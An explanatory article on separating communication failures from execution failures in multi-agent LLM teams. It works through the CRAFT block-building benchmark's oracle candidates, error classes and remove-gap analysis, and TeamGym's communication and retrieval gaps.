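# Telling communication failures from execution failures in multi-agent AI systems graded by language models

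## What is the difference between a communication failure and an execution failure?

In research on language models, a multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on one task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a large language model plus the software around it, such as tools, memory and a communication protocol. Organisations have begun to build these systems partly because their work is already divided. For example, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll.

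A speaker is an agent whose messages another agent needs in order to act. The acting agent is the one that turns those messages into a move, a tool call or a final answer. If the team gets the task wrong, the fault may lie in what the speaker wrote or in what the acting agent did with it, and the final score is the same either way.

Suppose one agent, the speaker, sees a building plan and tells another, the builder, where to place the blocks. A blue block and a green block stand on the table, and the plan shows a red block on top of the blue one. In one run, the speaker writes "put the red block on the second level". The builder could put it on either block and picks the green one. In another run, the speaker writes "put the red block on top of the blue one", but the builder puts it on the green block. Both runs end with the same wrong board. The first is a communication failure because any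 builder would have had to guess between the two places, while the second is an execution failure because the message contained everything the builder needed.

To tell these runs apart, researchers need the trace as well as the score. The trace is the full record of a run, including messages, reasoning, actions and results. Researchers often also need an oracle, a program with access to the true solution, which they use for measurement. A team in real use would not have one. When there are thousands of traces, researchers usually give them to an LLM grader, a language model that answers set questions about each trace, such as "Did the messages identify where the block goes?"

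### The two definitions

A communication failure occurs when a competent acting agent could not have found an available correct action from the messages taken together. An execution failure occurs when the messages were sufficient, but the acting agent misread them, reasoned wrongly or carried out the action wrongly.

The wording for communication failure follows Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, a benchmark that is roughly a larger version of the block example. Three speakers, called Directors, each see one side of a target structure. One acting agent, the Builder, sees only the current board and the Directors' messages. Nath and colleagues imagine an ideal listener that hears all three Directors at once, and write L(z\* | u₁, u₂, u₃, c) for the probability this listener gives to the intended result z\* after messages u₁ to u₃ in the shared context c. Communication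 has failed when that probability is too low even though z\* was reachable, meaning the oracle could verify at least one move that made progress. The formula does not set a threshold for "too low", so a grader decides in the experiments.

By this definition, communication can fail even when every speaker does its own job well. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the warehouse delivered, and the team must decide whether they match. If the agents exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, each correctly reports 50% whatever it has seen, and the pair learns nothing. The fault is in the protocol, which should have had the agents exchange connector types instead.

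### Four stages, and the one in dispute

Between a fact and a result there are four stages at which things can go wrong:

1. Knowing: the speaker has the fact right.
2. Saying: the speaker puts it into a message.
3. Understanding: the acting agent reads the message correctly.
4. Doing: the acting agent carries out the right action.

Failures of knowing and of saying both count as communication failures. The label is slightly odd for knowing, since a speaker that misreads the plan may send a clear but false message. It still applies because no competent builder could find the correct move from that message. In CRAFT, each Director writes private reasoning and then a public message, so the two stages can be examined separately. A Director can identify the missing block in its private reasoning and then describe it too loosely in its public message.

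A failure to do the task is plainly an execution failure, but the literature disagrees on how to classify a failure to understand the message. The definitions above count a misunderstanding as the acting agent's execution failure if the message was good enough for a competent reader.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, make nearly the same distinction. They divided the input of algorithmic problems among teams of up to 100 agents and sorted the runs by what went wrong. In 28.6% of the runs they found a "computation error", meaning that the log showed an agent had received all the data and still answered wrongly, in one case with 619 instead of 620. In 37.2% an agent had submitted an answer before gathering enough data. A run could fall into both categories. These early answers are hard to classify. For example, one agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 teammates. This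 is an execution failure if the other 72 would have replied when asked, because a competent agent would have kept asking. If they would not have replied, the early answer hid a communication failure.

Many researchers define the boundary differently. Reid and colleagues list agents that ignore each other, forget a message or misinterpret it among "inter-agent communication failures". *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also classifies mismatched interpretations and ignored evidence as communication failures. A widely used scheme from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "inter-agent misalignment" that includes withheld information, ignored input and actions that do not match the agent's own reasoning, so it covers both kinds of failure. For Chu and Shen, effective communication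 requires a format that preserves the needed information, a sender that picks the relevant evidence and a recipient that uses the message correctly.

There is a decent case for the wider usage. In ordinary speech, people have not communicated until the other person has understood, and a misreading is often partly the writer's fault. In an example invented by Reid and colleagues, a power-grid agent tells a public-relations agent "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that the substation is out of danger but still fragile. The public-relations agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and announces that residents may resume normal use, which overloads the substation. Even by the narrower definition, this was probably a communication failure, because the message left out the one fact a reader outside engineering needed, that the substation could not yet carry a full load. If the message had included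 that warning and the public-relations agent had skipped over it, it would have been an execution failure.

The narrower definition is more practical because it can be tested. A message is a fixed piece of text, so an experimenter can give the same text to a different reader to test whether it would have been enough for a good one. Asking "did communication succeed?" doesn't separate the message's quality from the reader's performance.

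Where a study draws the line also greatly changes the share of failures it counts as communication failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 problem reports from 21 software projects, with 2.6% under "communication issue" and 22.0% under "orchestration and execution issue". But the larger category includes 62 reports about coordination and handoffs between agents, about 6.6% of the total, as well as cases where context was lost between agents. Moving just those 62 reports to the communication category would more than triple its share.

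The word "competent" is still the weak point in the definitions. Chu and Shen gave a reader model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code and asked it to look up one of them. With an allowance of 4,096 tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word), the model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With 32,768 tokens and an identical prompt, it answered all 25. The messages had not changed, so the three errors were execution failures, but only because the standard is a reader with enough tokens to reason. Anyone who reports a failure rate therefore has to state which reader they used as the standard.

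### Four possible outcomes

Whether the messages were sufficient and whether the action was correct are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sufficient | The team worked as intended | Execution failure |
| Messages not sufficient | Success by luck, or by information from elsewhere | Communication failure; the acting agent may be weak too |

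The lower left cell is easy to overlook because people rarely investigate successes. In the block example, the vague message leads to the right board half the time. The same effect appears in another of Chu and Shen's experiments, where a table holder had to send yes-or-no entries without knowing which one its partner needed. The message limit was too small for the whole table, yet the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. The entries were evenly split between yes and no, so a partner who never received the needed entry could still guess correctly about half the time, and some of the 74 correct answers were surely guesses.

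In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages without altering the agents' own reasoning. Of 15,882 runs in which the damage reached its target, 1,457 succeeded even though the trace recorded a harmful effect downstream. Not all of these successes were luck. In some team layouts the evidence could reach the deciding agent by another route, so the messages taken together may have been sufficient. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates between agents. That figure includes reasoning mistakes as well as poor exchanges, so it does not estimate the lower left cell, but it suggests that a correct answer is weak evidence of a clean run. A researcher who counts poor messages only among failed runs will undercount them.

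The lower right cell is ambiguous too. When the messages were insufficient, we can infer little about the acting agent from a wrong action, because the agent might have failed even with perfect instructions.

### Blame as a replacement test

Both definitions rely on a counterfactual idea of blame, in which a part is at fault if replacing it with a good one, and leaving the rest alone, would have changed the outcome. In the run with the clear message, a careful builder would have put the red block on the blue one, so the original builder is at fault. In the run with the vague message, even a careful builder would have had to guess, so the speaker is at fault. *BLADE* (2026) applies the idea to single steps. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust.

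The test can find no agent responsible when more than one is at fault. If the speaker is vague and the builder also ignores colours, replacing only one of them may not make the run succeed. Redundancy has a similar effect. When two speakers send the same wrong colour, silencing one leaves the other's message in place, and *HANSARD* (2026) notes that under redundancy the effect of removing any single agent is close to zero. One solution, used in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is to test groups of agents. An agent then shares responsibility if its behaviour completes a set that together guarantees the outcome.

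It can also identify too many causes. An agent assigned to check the others' work is a cause of nearly every error it should have caught, and *AUDITA* (2026) concludes that naming only the agent that made the error leaves out a joint cause in almost every incident. With Chu and Shen's compressed table, more room for reasoning corrected the three wrong answers, but a different protocol that let the reader ask for its entry first also scored 25 out of 25. Since either change would have altered the outcome, the definitions settle such cases by starting with the messages. If the messages were sufficient for a competent reader, the failure is one of execution, even if a message that was easier to use would have prevented it.

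### Why the distinction matters, and how to draw it

A communication failure calls for better messages or a better protocol for who tells what to whom, whereas an execution failure calls for a better acting agent or more time for the existing one. Zhou and colleagues compared two repairs on runs with damaged messages. Switching to a layout that gave evidence an alternative route recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, compared with between 0.2% and 4.5% for switching to a different language model. This shows how little a team may gain from a new model when the evidence never arrived. Because these were communication failures by construction, the gap doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

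Researchers have three broad ways to separate communication failures from execution failures. One is to hold either communication or execution constant, so that any remaining variation comes from the other. CRAFT does this with oracle candidates, a short list of moves that the oracle has verified as correct. The Builder only has to pick the one described.

They can also compare conditions. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took sets of facts that were individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a correct decision, and gave them either to one model or in pieces to a team. The team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower on average. That drop combines the effects of failing to state facts and failing to understand them. A replay allows a finer comparison because the experimenter reruns part of a recorded run with one element changed, such as a single message, and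 holds the rest fixed.

They can also read the trace, by eye or with an LLM grader. This needs no rerun and may be the only option for a failure that has already happened in real use. It is also the easiest method to get wrong because, as Cemri and colleagues point out, the same surface behaviour can have different root causes. For example, a fact may be missing from the final answer because the speaker never sent it or because the acting agent ignored it.

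## How do oracle candidates separate the speakers from the acting agent?

A fair test of the speakers needs a competent acting agent, but no real model is competent at everything. Oracle candidates address this by making the acting agent's job easier. In CRAFT, Nath and colleagues give the Builder a list of up to five verified moves on each turn. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the Builder in every game. The study tests 15 models as Directors, with the same model playing all three Directors in each game. If some teams then build much more than others, the most likely reason is the Directors' messages.

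### The building task

CRAFT is a text-only version of a Lego puzzle for groups of people from Yifan Zhu and colleagues' *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026). The board is a three-by-three grid, and each cell can hold a stack of up to three blocks. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes. A small block fills one cell, and a large one covers two neighbouring cells.

Director 1 sees the left wall of the finished structure, Director 2 the far wall and Director 3 the right wall. Each wall covers three cells at all three heights, and the far wall shares a corner with each side wall. The centre cell and the cell directly in front of the Builder are not part of any of these walls.

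A director can misjudge a block's size from a flat view of one wall. If a large block runs along the far wall into the left corner, Director 2 sees all of it, while Director 1 sees only its end, which looks like a small block. Director 1 can then describe its view accurately and still ask for the wrong block.

A game starts with an empty board and lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, the program randomly picks one to three Directors to speak. Each reads its private view, the current board and the conversation so far, reasons in private, and then writes a public message. The Directors play fixed personalities, which makes their wording more varied. The Builder reads that turn's messages and places one block, removes one block or asks for clarification. A game engine enforces the physics. For example, only the top block of a stack can come off, and a large block needs two stacks of equal height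 under it. A move that breaks these rules leaves the board unchanged but still uses up the turn.

Every model directs the same 20 structures (seven simple, eight medium and five complex), for 300 games in all. The structures contain between 21 and 25 blocks. That count apparently includes both halves of each large block, because a team can add at most one block per turn and 16 of the 300 games still finished before turn 20. Either way, a team that wastes several turns has almost no chance of finishing.

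### What a good Director would say

To describe what the Directors ought to do, Nath and colleagues use the "bounded pragmatic speaker", a model of language use that Khanh Nguyen proposed in 2024. "Pragmatic" refers to choosing words for their effect on a listener, and "bounded" to the limits on how well a real speaker can do this. The formula is:

S_bps(u | z\*, c) ∝ S_base(u | z\*, c) × L(z\* | u, c)

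Here u is a possible message, z\* is what the speaker intends to get across, and c is the context. S_base is the probability that the underlying language model would write u given z\* and c. L is the speaker's estimate of the probability that someone who reads u in context c would arrive at z\*. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". S_bps, the probability that the speaker sends u, is the product of S_base and L, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1.

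For example, suppose a Director has two possible messages, "blue block on the left" and "large blue block across the left and middle of my bottom layer". The base model would write the short one 75% of the time and the long one 25% of the time. A listener would find the right move 20% of the time from the short message and 90% of the time from the long one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each message gives 0.15 and 0.225, which rescale to 40% and 60%. The listener term therefore raises the long message's probability from 25% to 60%.

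With three Directors, the formula becomes:

π\*(u₁, u₂, u₃ | z\*, c) ∝ S₁(u₁ | z₁\*, c₁) × S₂(u₂ | z₂\*, c₂) × S₃(u₃ | z₃\*, c₃) × L(z\* | u₁, u₂, u₃, c)

On the left, π\* is the probability that an ideal team sends these three messages together. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three base speakers. Each Director's intention (z₁\*, for example) is the difference between its own wall in the target and the same wall on the current board, and z\* is the three intentions combined. Each private context (c₁, for example) contains the Director's view, the conversation so far and the other Directors' messages on that turn. The c without a number is what everyone can see. The equation has three speaker terms but only one listener term because the Builder reads all the messages together.

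Because the formula has a single listener term, L, a team can fail even when every message is good on its own. An individual Director can pick the wrong missing block, repeat or muddy what the others have said, or reason correctly but leave an important detail out of the message. A team can avoid all of these errors and still leave L too low. Suppose the large block in the far left corner is orange. Director 1 asks for a small orange block there and Director 2 asks for a large one. Each message is clear and faithful to its Director's view, so S₁ and S₂ may be high, but the Builder has now heard two sizes for the same cell. The formula rewards messages that resolve such conflicts, as in an example from Nath and colleagues where Director 2 notices the mismatch and corrects it before the Builder acts.

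The proof that ideal Directors follow the three-speaker formula uses a specific form of the listener, with L proportional to exp(λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃). R₁ is the task progress that Director 1's message brings about, λ₁ is the weight the Builder gives to that Director, and likewise for the other two. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the expression splits into three separate speaker formulas, one per Director. This is convenient but fits poorly with the idea of group failure, because each R depends only on its own Director's message. The listener therefore has no term for two messages that clash, and any such effect has to enter through the private contexts. The general L can take clashes into account.

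The weights seem close to equal. The Builder has to say whose instruction it followed, and on correct moves it credited Directors 1, 2 and 3 with average shares of 0.332, 0.352 and 0.316. These shares only record whom the Builder named, and it might have made the same move without that Director's message.

On one reading of the formula, communication fails when L is too low for a reachable z\*, but no log contains a value for L. Nath and colleagues' formal definition is a rule that a program can apply. It counts a turn as a communication failure if at least one verified candidate was available and the Builder did not select one. The reasoning is that the Builder had a right answer available, so the Directors must have failed to point it out. This inference depends on the assumption that a Builder with the list makes no mistakes of its own.

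### How the program makes the list

At the start of each turn, the oracle goes through the nine cells and compares the current stack in each with the target stack.

- If the current stack is shorter, it proposes placing the next block the target needs. The proposal includes the colour, the size and, for a large block, the second cell.
- If the current stack is taller, it proposes removing the top block.
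- If the heights match but one of the blocks is wrong, it also proposes removing the top block. That may be the wrong block itself or a correct block that has to come off first.

The program then tries each proposal on a copy of the game, keeps the ones that work and put the right block in the right place, and samples up to five of them. The random seed depends only on the structure and the turn number, so two teams with the same board on the same turn get the same list.

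The Builder sees each candidate as a short line of code. For instance, "PLACE gs @ (0,1) layer 0" means placing a small green block on the bottom layer, in the middle of the far row. The Builder's instructions are to choose the candidate that at least one Director seems to be asking for, and to request clarification if no candidate clearly matches.

With the list, the Builder mostly has to match a description to one of five options. Without it, the Builder would have to work out the physics, translate each Director's "left" and "right" into its own, and choose from many more placements. An empty board allows 105: five colours of small block in nine cells, and five colours of large block across 12 pairs of neighbouring cells. All five options on the list are correct, so a Builder that ignored the Directors and picked one at random would do perfectly. The method therefore relies on the Builder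 following its instructions.

The Builder still writes out its move in full, so it can make a move that isn't on the list, or choose a listed move and leave out a detail. If a turn has no candidates, the Builder works from the messages alone.

The Builder also hardly ever asked for clarification. It made at most one such request for each Director model, in a set of 385 to 400 turns. People play this kind of puzzle very differently. In one transcript from the human version, reproduced by Nath and colleagues, the group exchanged 23 remarks in about 30 seconds before removing one small red block, and many were questions such as "Right here?" When the messages in a CRAFT turn matched nothing on the list, the turn will nearly always appear in the logs as a wrong move, because the Builder guessed when it should have asked.

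Later studies have changed this setup. In *ECHO* (2026), the list contains up to eight moves, GPT-4.1-mini plays the Directors, and the Builder is the agent being trained. The Builder may ask clarifying questions when it cannot infer a move. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) uses the same simulator but instead gives the Builder a tool for trying out the Directors' instructions before acting. The Builder then carries out the instruction with the best result. With this tool, the Builder no longer has to judge which Director to trust, whereas CRAFT's list relieves it of judging which moves are correct.

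### Progress and correct turns

Several of the results come from the game logs, without an LLM grader. Newer models have replaced the ones in these games, so the figures illustrate the method but don't show how current systems rank.

Progress is the average of three scores at the end of the game. The first is the overlap between the blocks on the board and those in the target, compared cell by cell and ignoring stacking order. The second is the share of the target's blocks that are in the right cell at the right height. The third is the share of cells that contain exactly the right set of blocks. The table gives the progress that Nath and colleagues measured for each Director model, along with its oracle adherence (the share of turns with an available candidate in which the Builder made a correct move), two kinds of error and the "remove gap", a measure of unnecessary removals.

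| Model playing the Directors | Progress | Oracle adherence | Layer errors | Wrong position | Remove gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.675 | 0.823 | 0.061 | 0.012 | +0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.631 | 0.759 | 0.094 | 0.009 | −0.124 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.612 | 0.817 | 0.070 | 0.018 | −0.116 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.014 | +0.056 |
| Llama-8B | 0.586 | 0.774 | 0.119 | 0.006 | +0.080 |
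| Gemma-9B | 0.578 | 0.738 | 0.120 | 0.006 | −0.084 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.557 | 0.682 | 0.170 | 0.017 | +0.047 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.476 | 0.616 | 0.209 | 0.011 | +0.229 |
| DeepSeek-Lite | 0.419 | 0.711 | 0.086 | 0.026 | −0.275 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.339 | 0.453 | 0.306 | 0.089 | +0.374 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.333 | 0.513 | 0.281 | 0.051 | +0.254 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.312 | 0.457 | 0.297 | 0.091 | +0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.449 | 0.258 | 0.130 | +0.265 |
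| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.257 | 0.412 | 0.284 | 0.156 | +0.402 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.257 | 0.401 | 0.365 | 0.074 | +0.467 |

The standard errors on progress are between 0.03 and 0.06, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The spread between the highest and lowest models is far too wide to be noise. Nath and colleagues had predicted such a spread if communication was limiting the teams, since every team had the same Builder and the same structures.

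Across the 15 models' games, at least one verified candidate move was available on 5,382 of 5,946 turns (91%). The Builder made a correct move on 3,300 of those 5,382 turns (61%). The weaker teams did not run out of correct moves either. A candidate was available on about 98% of turns with Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing, compared with about 85% for Gemini-3-Flash, probably because an emptier board has more correct moves left. So the low scores do not come from earlier mistakes making the boards impossible to finish.

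Across the models, oracle adherence and progress have a correlation of 0.962. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the oracle lists only moves that make progress, so a team that makes more of them will almost inevitably get further. DeepSeek-Lite is the one clear exception, with adherence of 0.711 but progress of 0.419. The oracle listed a removal on 43% of DeepSeek-Lite's turns, compared with 15% overall, which suggests that the team kept placing wrong blocks and leaving them on the board.

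Surprisingly, the eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did better than the seven proprietary models, which Nath and colleagues call "frontier" models. Mean progress was 0.525 for the open-weight group and 0.387 for the proprietary group. Mistral-7B, with about seven billion parameters, scored more than twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The "frontier" label is loose, since the group includes GPT-4o-mini and a Flash-Lite model, and the two groups also ran with different output limits and sampling settings. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than Mistral-7B on most other tasks, so its low score needs an explanation.

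### What kind of mistakes the Builder made

Nath and colleagues sorted the wrong moves by replaying the saved logs through a fixed set of rules. If the game engine rejected a move, the error message determines its class: a layer error (the wrong height in a stack), a span error (a problem with the second cell of a large block) or some other rejection. If the engine accepted the move, the rules compare it with the oracle's candidate moves. A move with the wrong action or cell counts as a wrong position, one with the right cell but the wrong block as a wrong colour, and one with the right block but the wrong second cell as a wrong span. A move that fully matches a candidate is correct. The rules always give the same counts for the same logs, which is a considerable advantage over a grader.

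Layer errors were the largest class for 13 of the 15 models, ranging from 6.1% of turns with Gemini-3-Flash to 36.5% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Director 1 asked for a small green block on the "second level" of a cell that already held two blocks. The Builder tried the second level, but only the third was free. Nath and colleagues take errors like this to mean that the Directors usually knew the right place but gave the wrong height. That explanation is plausible here, although the Builder's instructions told it to count the stack itself and never trust a Director's layer.

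Span errors were the main problem for Gemini-3-Flash, at 9.5% of turns. On turn 10 of one game, Director 3 asked for "a small yellow block" at the bottom right of its wall. The oracle's move was to place a large yellow block on the left wall, which Director 3 could not see. The Builder switched to a large block, perhaps because the list had one, but left out the second cell, and the move failed. Director 3 had not described the oracle's move, and the Builder neither followed the message exactly nor asked for clarification. Both agents may therefore have contributed to the error, but the rules record only a span error.

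Wrong positions were most common with Gemini-2.5-Flash (15.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.0%). Each Director describes places from where it sits, so the same words can refer to different cells. On the first turn of one DeepSeek-Lite game, Directors 2 and 3 both asked for a large orange block across the "middle and right of my bottom layer". For Director 2 that means the far wall, and for Director 3 the right wall. The Builder chose the right wall, but the oracle's placement was on the far wall, across the left and middle cells. The request also closely resembles a worked example in the Directors' instructions, so the model may have been copying the prompt instead of describing its view.

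These classes describe the move that went wrong, but determining whose fault it was takes further evidence. They are more useful for showing how many turns a mistake wastes. A move the engine rejects wastes one turn. If the engine accepts a wrong block, the team loses that turn, at least one more to remove the block, and possibly others to clear any blocks stacked on top of it.

### Removing too much

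The remove gap is the share of turns on which the team tried to remove a block, minus the share on which the oracle prescribed a removal. A positive gap means the team tried to remove blocks more often than it needed to. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite directing, the team attempted removals on 54.0% of turns, while the oracle prescribed one on 6.6%. Placements made up 95.4% of all the moves the oracle prescribed.

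Nath and colleagues call the resulting pattern a "correction spiral". Their main example comes from a game with Qwen-32B as the Directors. In one cell, a large orange block lay on top of a large blue one. On turn 10, Director 1 asked the Builder to remove the orange block from the bottom layer, but it was on the middle layer. The engine rejected the move and returned a message that the top block had to come off first. On turns 11 and 12, the Builder followed Director 3 instead, removed one small orange block and placed another, and progress rose to 0.386. On turn 13, Directors 1 and 2 repeated the mistaken request, and the Builder tried it again. On turn 14, Director 3, who could not see that part of the structure, endorsed the request too, and the same move failed a third time. Throughout these five turns, the oracle was recommending a small green block in the far left corner, which no Director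 mentioned.

Part of the trouble was that the Directors reached the same instruction again after a failure, because the board had not changed and they had no record of why the move had failed.

With GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, over-removal began within the first three turns, when there had been little time to make mistakes. Nath and colleagues therefore see it as a tendency of the Directors rather than a reaction to earlier mistakes. On their account, a Director that reasons hard about its own wall detects many differences between the board and the target, and the resulting corrections use up turns the team needed for building.

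They test this account with a mediation analysis, a way of checking whether one factor affects an outcome by way of another. The starting factor is the extent to which a Director's messages concentrate on what only that Director can see, as scored by an LLM grader. The proposed intermediate step is the remove gap, and the outcome is progress. Each of the 15 models supplies one data point. The analysis has three steps:

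1. The focus on unique information accounts for 33.0% of the variation in progress between models. The relationship is negative, so models with more of this focus made less progress.
2. The remove gap alone accounts for 60.9%.
3. The two together account for 63.3%, only 2.4 percentage points more than the remove gap alone.

Once the remove gap is in the statistical model, the Directors' focus on unique information adds almost nothing to predicting progress. The remaining correlation between that focus and progress is −0.247 (p = 0.374), which could easily be chance. Nath and colleagues conclude that the remove gap fully explains the relationship, and that the sophistication that makes frontier models better individual communicators also makes them worse at working as a group.

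When the models were split into frontier and open-weight groups, the pattern held only for the frontier group, where the remove gap had a correlation of −0.970 with progress. Among the open-weight models, the correlation was −0.535, which is not statistically significant with eight models. In that group, a focus on unique information was associated with slightly more progress.

The finding that some Directors kept asking for removals, and that their teams built less, seems solid, but the causal explanation is much weaker. With 15 data points, a correlation of −0.247 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to +0.3, so "fully explains" is too strong. The numbers for the frontier group also look less secure. The seven pairs of values in the table above give a correlation of about −0.93, and the published p-value of 0.006 fits a sample of five models better than one of seven.

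The gap is also a rough measure. For Gemini-3-Flash, the published removal rates are 19.6% attempted and 7.3% prescribed, a difference of 12.3 percentage points, but the published gap is 1.8 points. Llama-8B has a gap of +0.080 in one table and −0.057 in another. The large gaps are more consistent. For the other six frontier models, the published rates differ by 0.134 to 0.474, and every model with a published gap above 0.25 has a difference of at least 0.26.

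A more serious problem is how the oracle makes its list. As Nath and colleagues describe the program, it proposes removing a wrong block only when the stack is at least as tall as the target. If the first block in a cell is wrong and the target has three blocks there, the program keeps proposing placements on top of it and proposes removals only once the stack is full. A Director that spots the mistake and calls for removing the block before anything covers it adds to the remove gap, even though most people would call that good building. This rule may also partly explain why the oracle's removal proposals rose sharply after turn 10, when more stacks would have reached their full height.

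It cannot account for everything. Removing a block from an empty board makes no sense, and the Qwen-32B team wasted two turns repeating a move the engine had already rejected. But some of the advice counted as over-correction in the remove gap may be reasonable, with the oracle listing the removal too late. Replaying the same games with removals listed as soon as a wrong block appears could show how much of the gap remains.

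## How much performance is lost when information has to be communicated?

Oracle candidates work only when a program can list the correct moves, and most jobs, such as writing a merger review one sentence at a time, have no such program. For these jobs, researchers can compare one model that has all the facts with a team of copies that have the same facts divided among them, and treat the drop in success rate as the performance lost to communication.

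The facts together must be sufficient to make the decision, or the single model will fail for lack of information. Each fact must also be necessary, or a team member might be able to decide without hearing from the others.

### Finding the necessary facts

Park and colleagues built TeamGym around sets of facts that meet both requirements. Let S be a set of facts about a problem, and let Ω(S) be all the problems that fit those facts, including the real one. For each problem q in Ω(S), let D\*(q) be the set of best decisions. S is sufficient if at least one decision is best for all of these problems:

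⋂ D\*(q) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over every q in Ω(S)

The set of facts is "pivotal" if it is sufficient and removing any single fact makes the intersection empty. For example, one TeamGym problem asks for a payroll tax amount, and one of its facts is George's payment of $5,012. Without that fact, the payment could be any amount, so no single tax figure is right for every possible payment.

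Nobody can go through every possible problem, so Park and colleagues approximate the definition with checks by language models:

1. They start from source documents, a reference decision and the reasoning behind it. If no reasoning exists, a model writes it.
2. They mark the passages that the reasoning relies on as candidate facts.
3. If the reasoning does not show whether the decision needs a candidate, they give a model such as GPT-5.5 all the candidates and check that it reaches the reference decision.
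4. They then remove one candidate at a time and ask whether the decision has become uncertain. If it has, the candidate stays. If not, it drops out.

Many existing questions were too easy for this purpose. CUAD, a collection of annotated contracts, includes questions that a single passage can answer, such as whether a contract contains a source-code escrow clause. Park and colleagues wrote new questions that depend on several passages. For 12 code-repair problems they used a looser test, because many different patches can fix the same fault.

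Later checks mostly supported the claim that the facts in each set were sufficient and necessary. GPT-5.4, which had no part in building the problems, reviewed 40 of them and agreed in 129 of 134 cases that removing a fact left part of the answer unsupported. Two human raters per field judged all 20 sampled sets sufficient, and for 18 of those sets both raters also judged every fact necessary.

GPT-5.5 also had to solve each problem at least once when given all the facts. This rules out impossible problems, but it slightly favors the single-model condition, at least for GPT-5.5, because no team had to pass a similar test.

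### Three conditions and two gaps

Park and colleagues ran eight models under three conditions:

- **One model, all facts.** A single model reads every fact and decides.
- **Team, facts.** Each team member holds one fact. A coordinator, which holds none, questions one member at a time and decides after 15 replies.
- **Team, documents.** The same team receives source documents, and each member has to find its fact in them.

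The "communication gap" is the drop in success rate from one model to a team that has the facts. The "retrieval gap" is the further drop when the team has to work from documents. The table gives success rates in per cent for each corpus (a collection of source documents), averaged over the eight models, and the gaps in percentage points.

| Corpus | One model, all facts | Team, facts | Team, documents | Communication gap | Retrieval gap |
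|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD (contracts) | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
| MAUD (merger agreements) | 88.3 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| eCFR Casebook (bank regulation) | 88.9 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
| MSLR (enforcement cases) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 37.5 |
| Multi-LexSum (litigation) | 62.5 | 30.2 | 20.2 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| SARA (tax) | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 | 26.4 | 29.1 |
| FinDVer (company filings) | 59.2 | 25.4 | 17.1 | 33.8 | 8.3 |
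| FinLongDocQA (annual reports) | 62.5 | 46.6 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 |
| EvidenceBench (biomedical papers) | 49.4 | 30.8 | 6.9 | 18.6 | 23.9 |
| SWE Atlas (questions about code) | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSWE (code repair) | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 63.4 | 40.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

Teams solve about two fifths of the problems when their members collectively hold all the facts, and about one fifth when they have to find the facts in documents.

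Small communication losses can produce a large gap, because every fact is necessary and losing one can make the whole decision wrong. SARA problems have 8.7 facts on average. If each fact independently has a 94% chance of reaching the coordinator intact, that is enough to produce the drop from 63.6% to 37.2%. For CUAD, where most problems have two facts, the corresponding chance is about 90%. This calculation is a simplification, since real losses are surely not independent.

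The averages also don't show how widely the models differed. GPT-5.5 had a mean communication gap of about 15 points, and about two thirds of that came from medical records and the two software corpora. Its score fell only from 93.3% to 91.1% on SARA and did not fall on FinDVer. The three small, older Gemma 3 models did much worse.

### What else is in the gaps

Park and colleagues caution that each gap is an aggregate contrast, meaning it combines the effects of every difference between the two conditions. The single model reads the facts itself, while the coordinator has to work out who knows what, ask good questions, and decide from the replies. If a member would have stated its fact but was never asked, the team loses the same point as if the member had garbled it.

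Performance also depends on the communication protocol and the limit on message length. In a separate experiment on SARA with three models, again with one fact per member, teams succeeded 59.8% of the time when the coordinator sent everyone the same question and 75.3% when each speaker picked the next. GPT-5.5 teams working from legal documents succeeded in 55.3% of runs with a limit of 32 tokens per message and 78.6% with a limit of 128. The shorter limit cut off messages in about 93% of runs.

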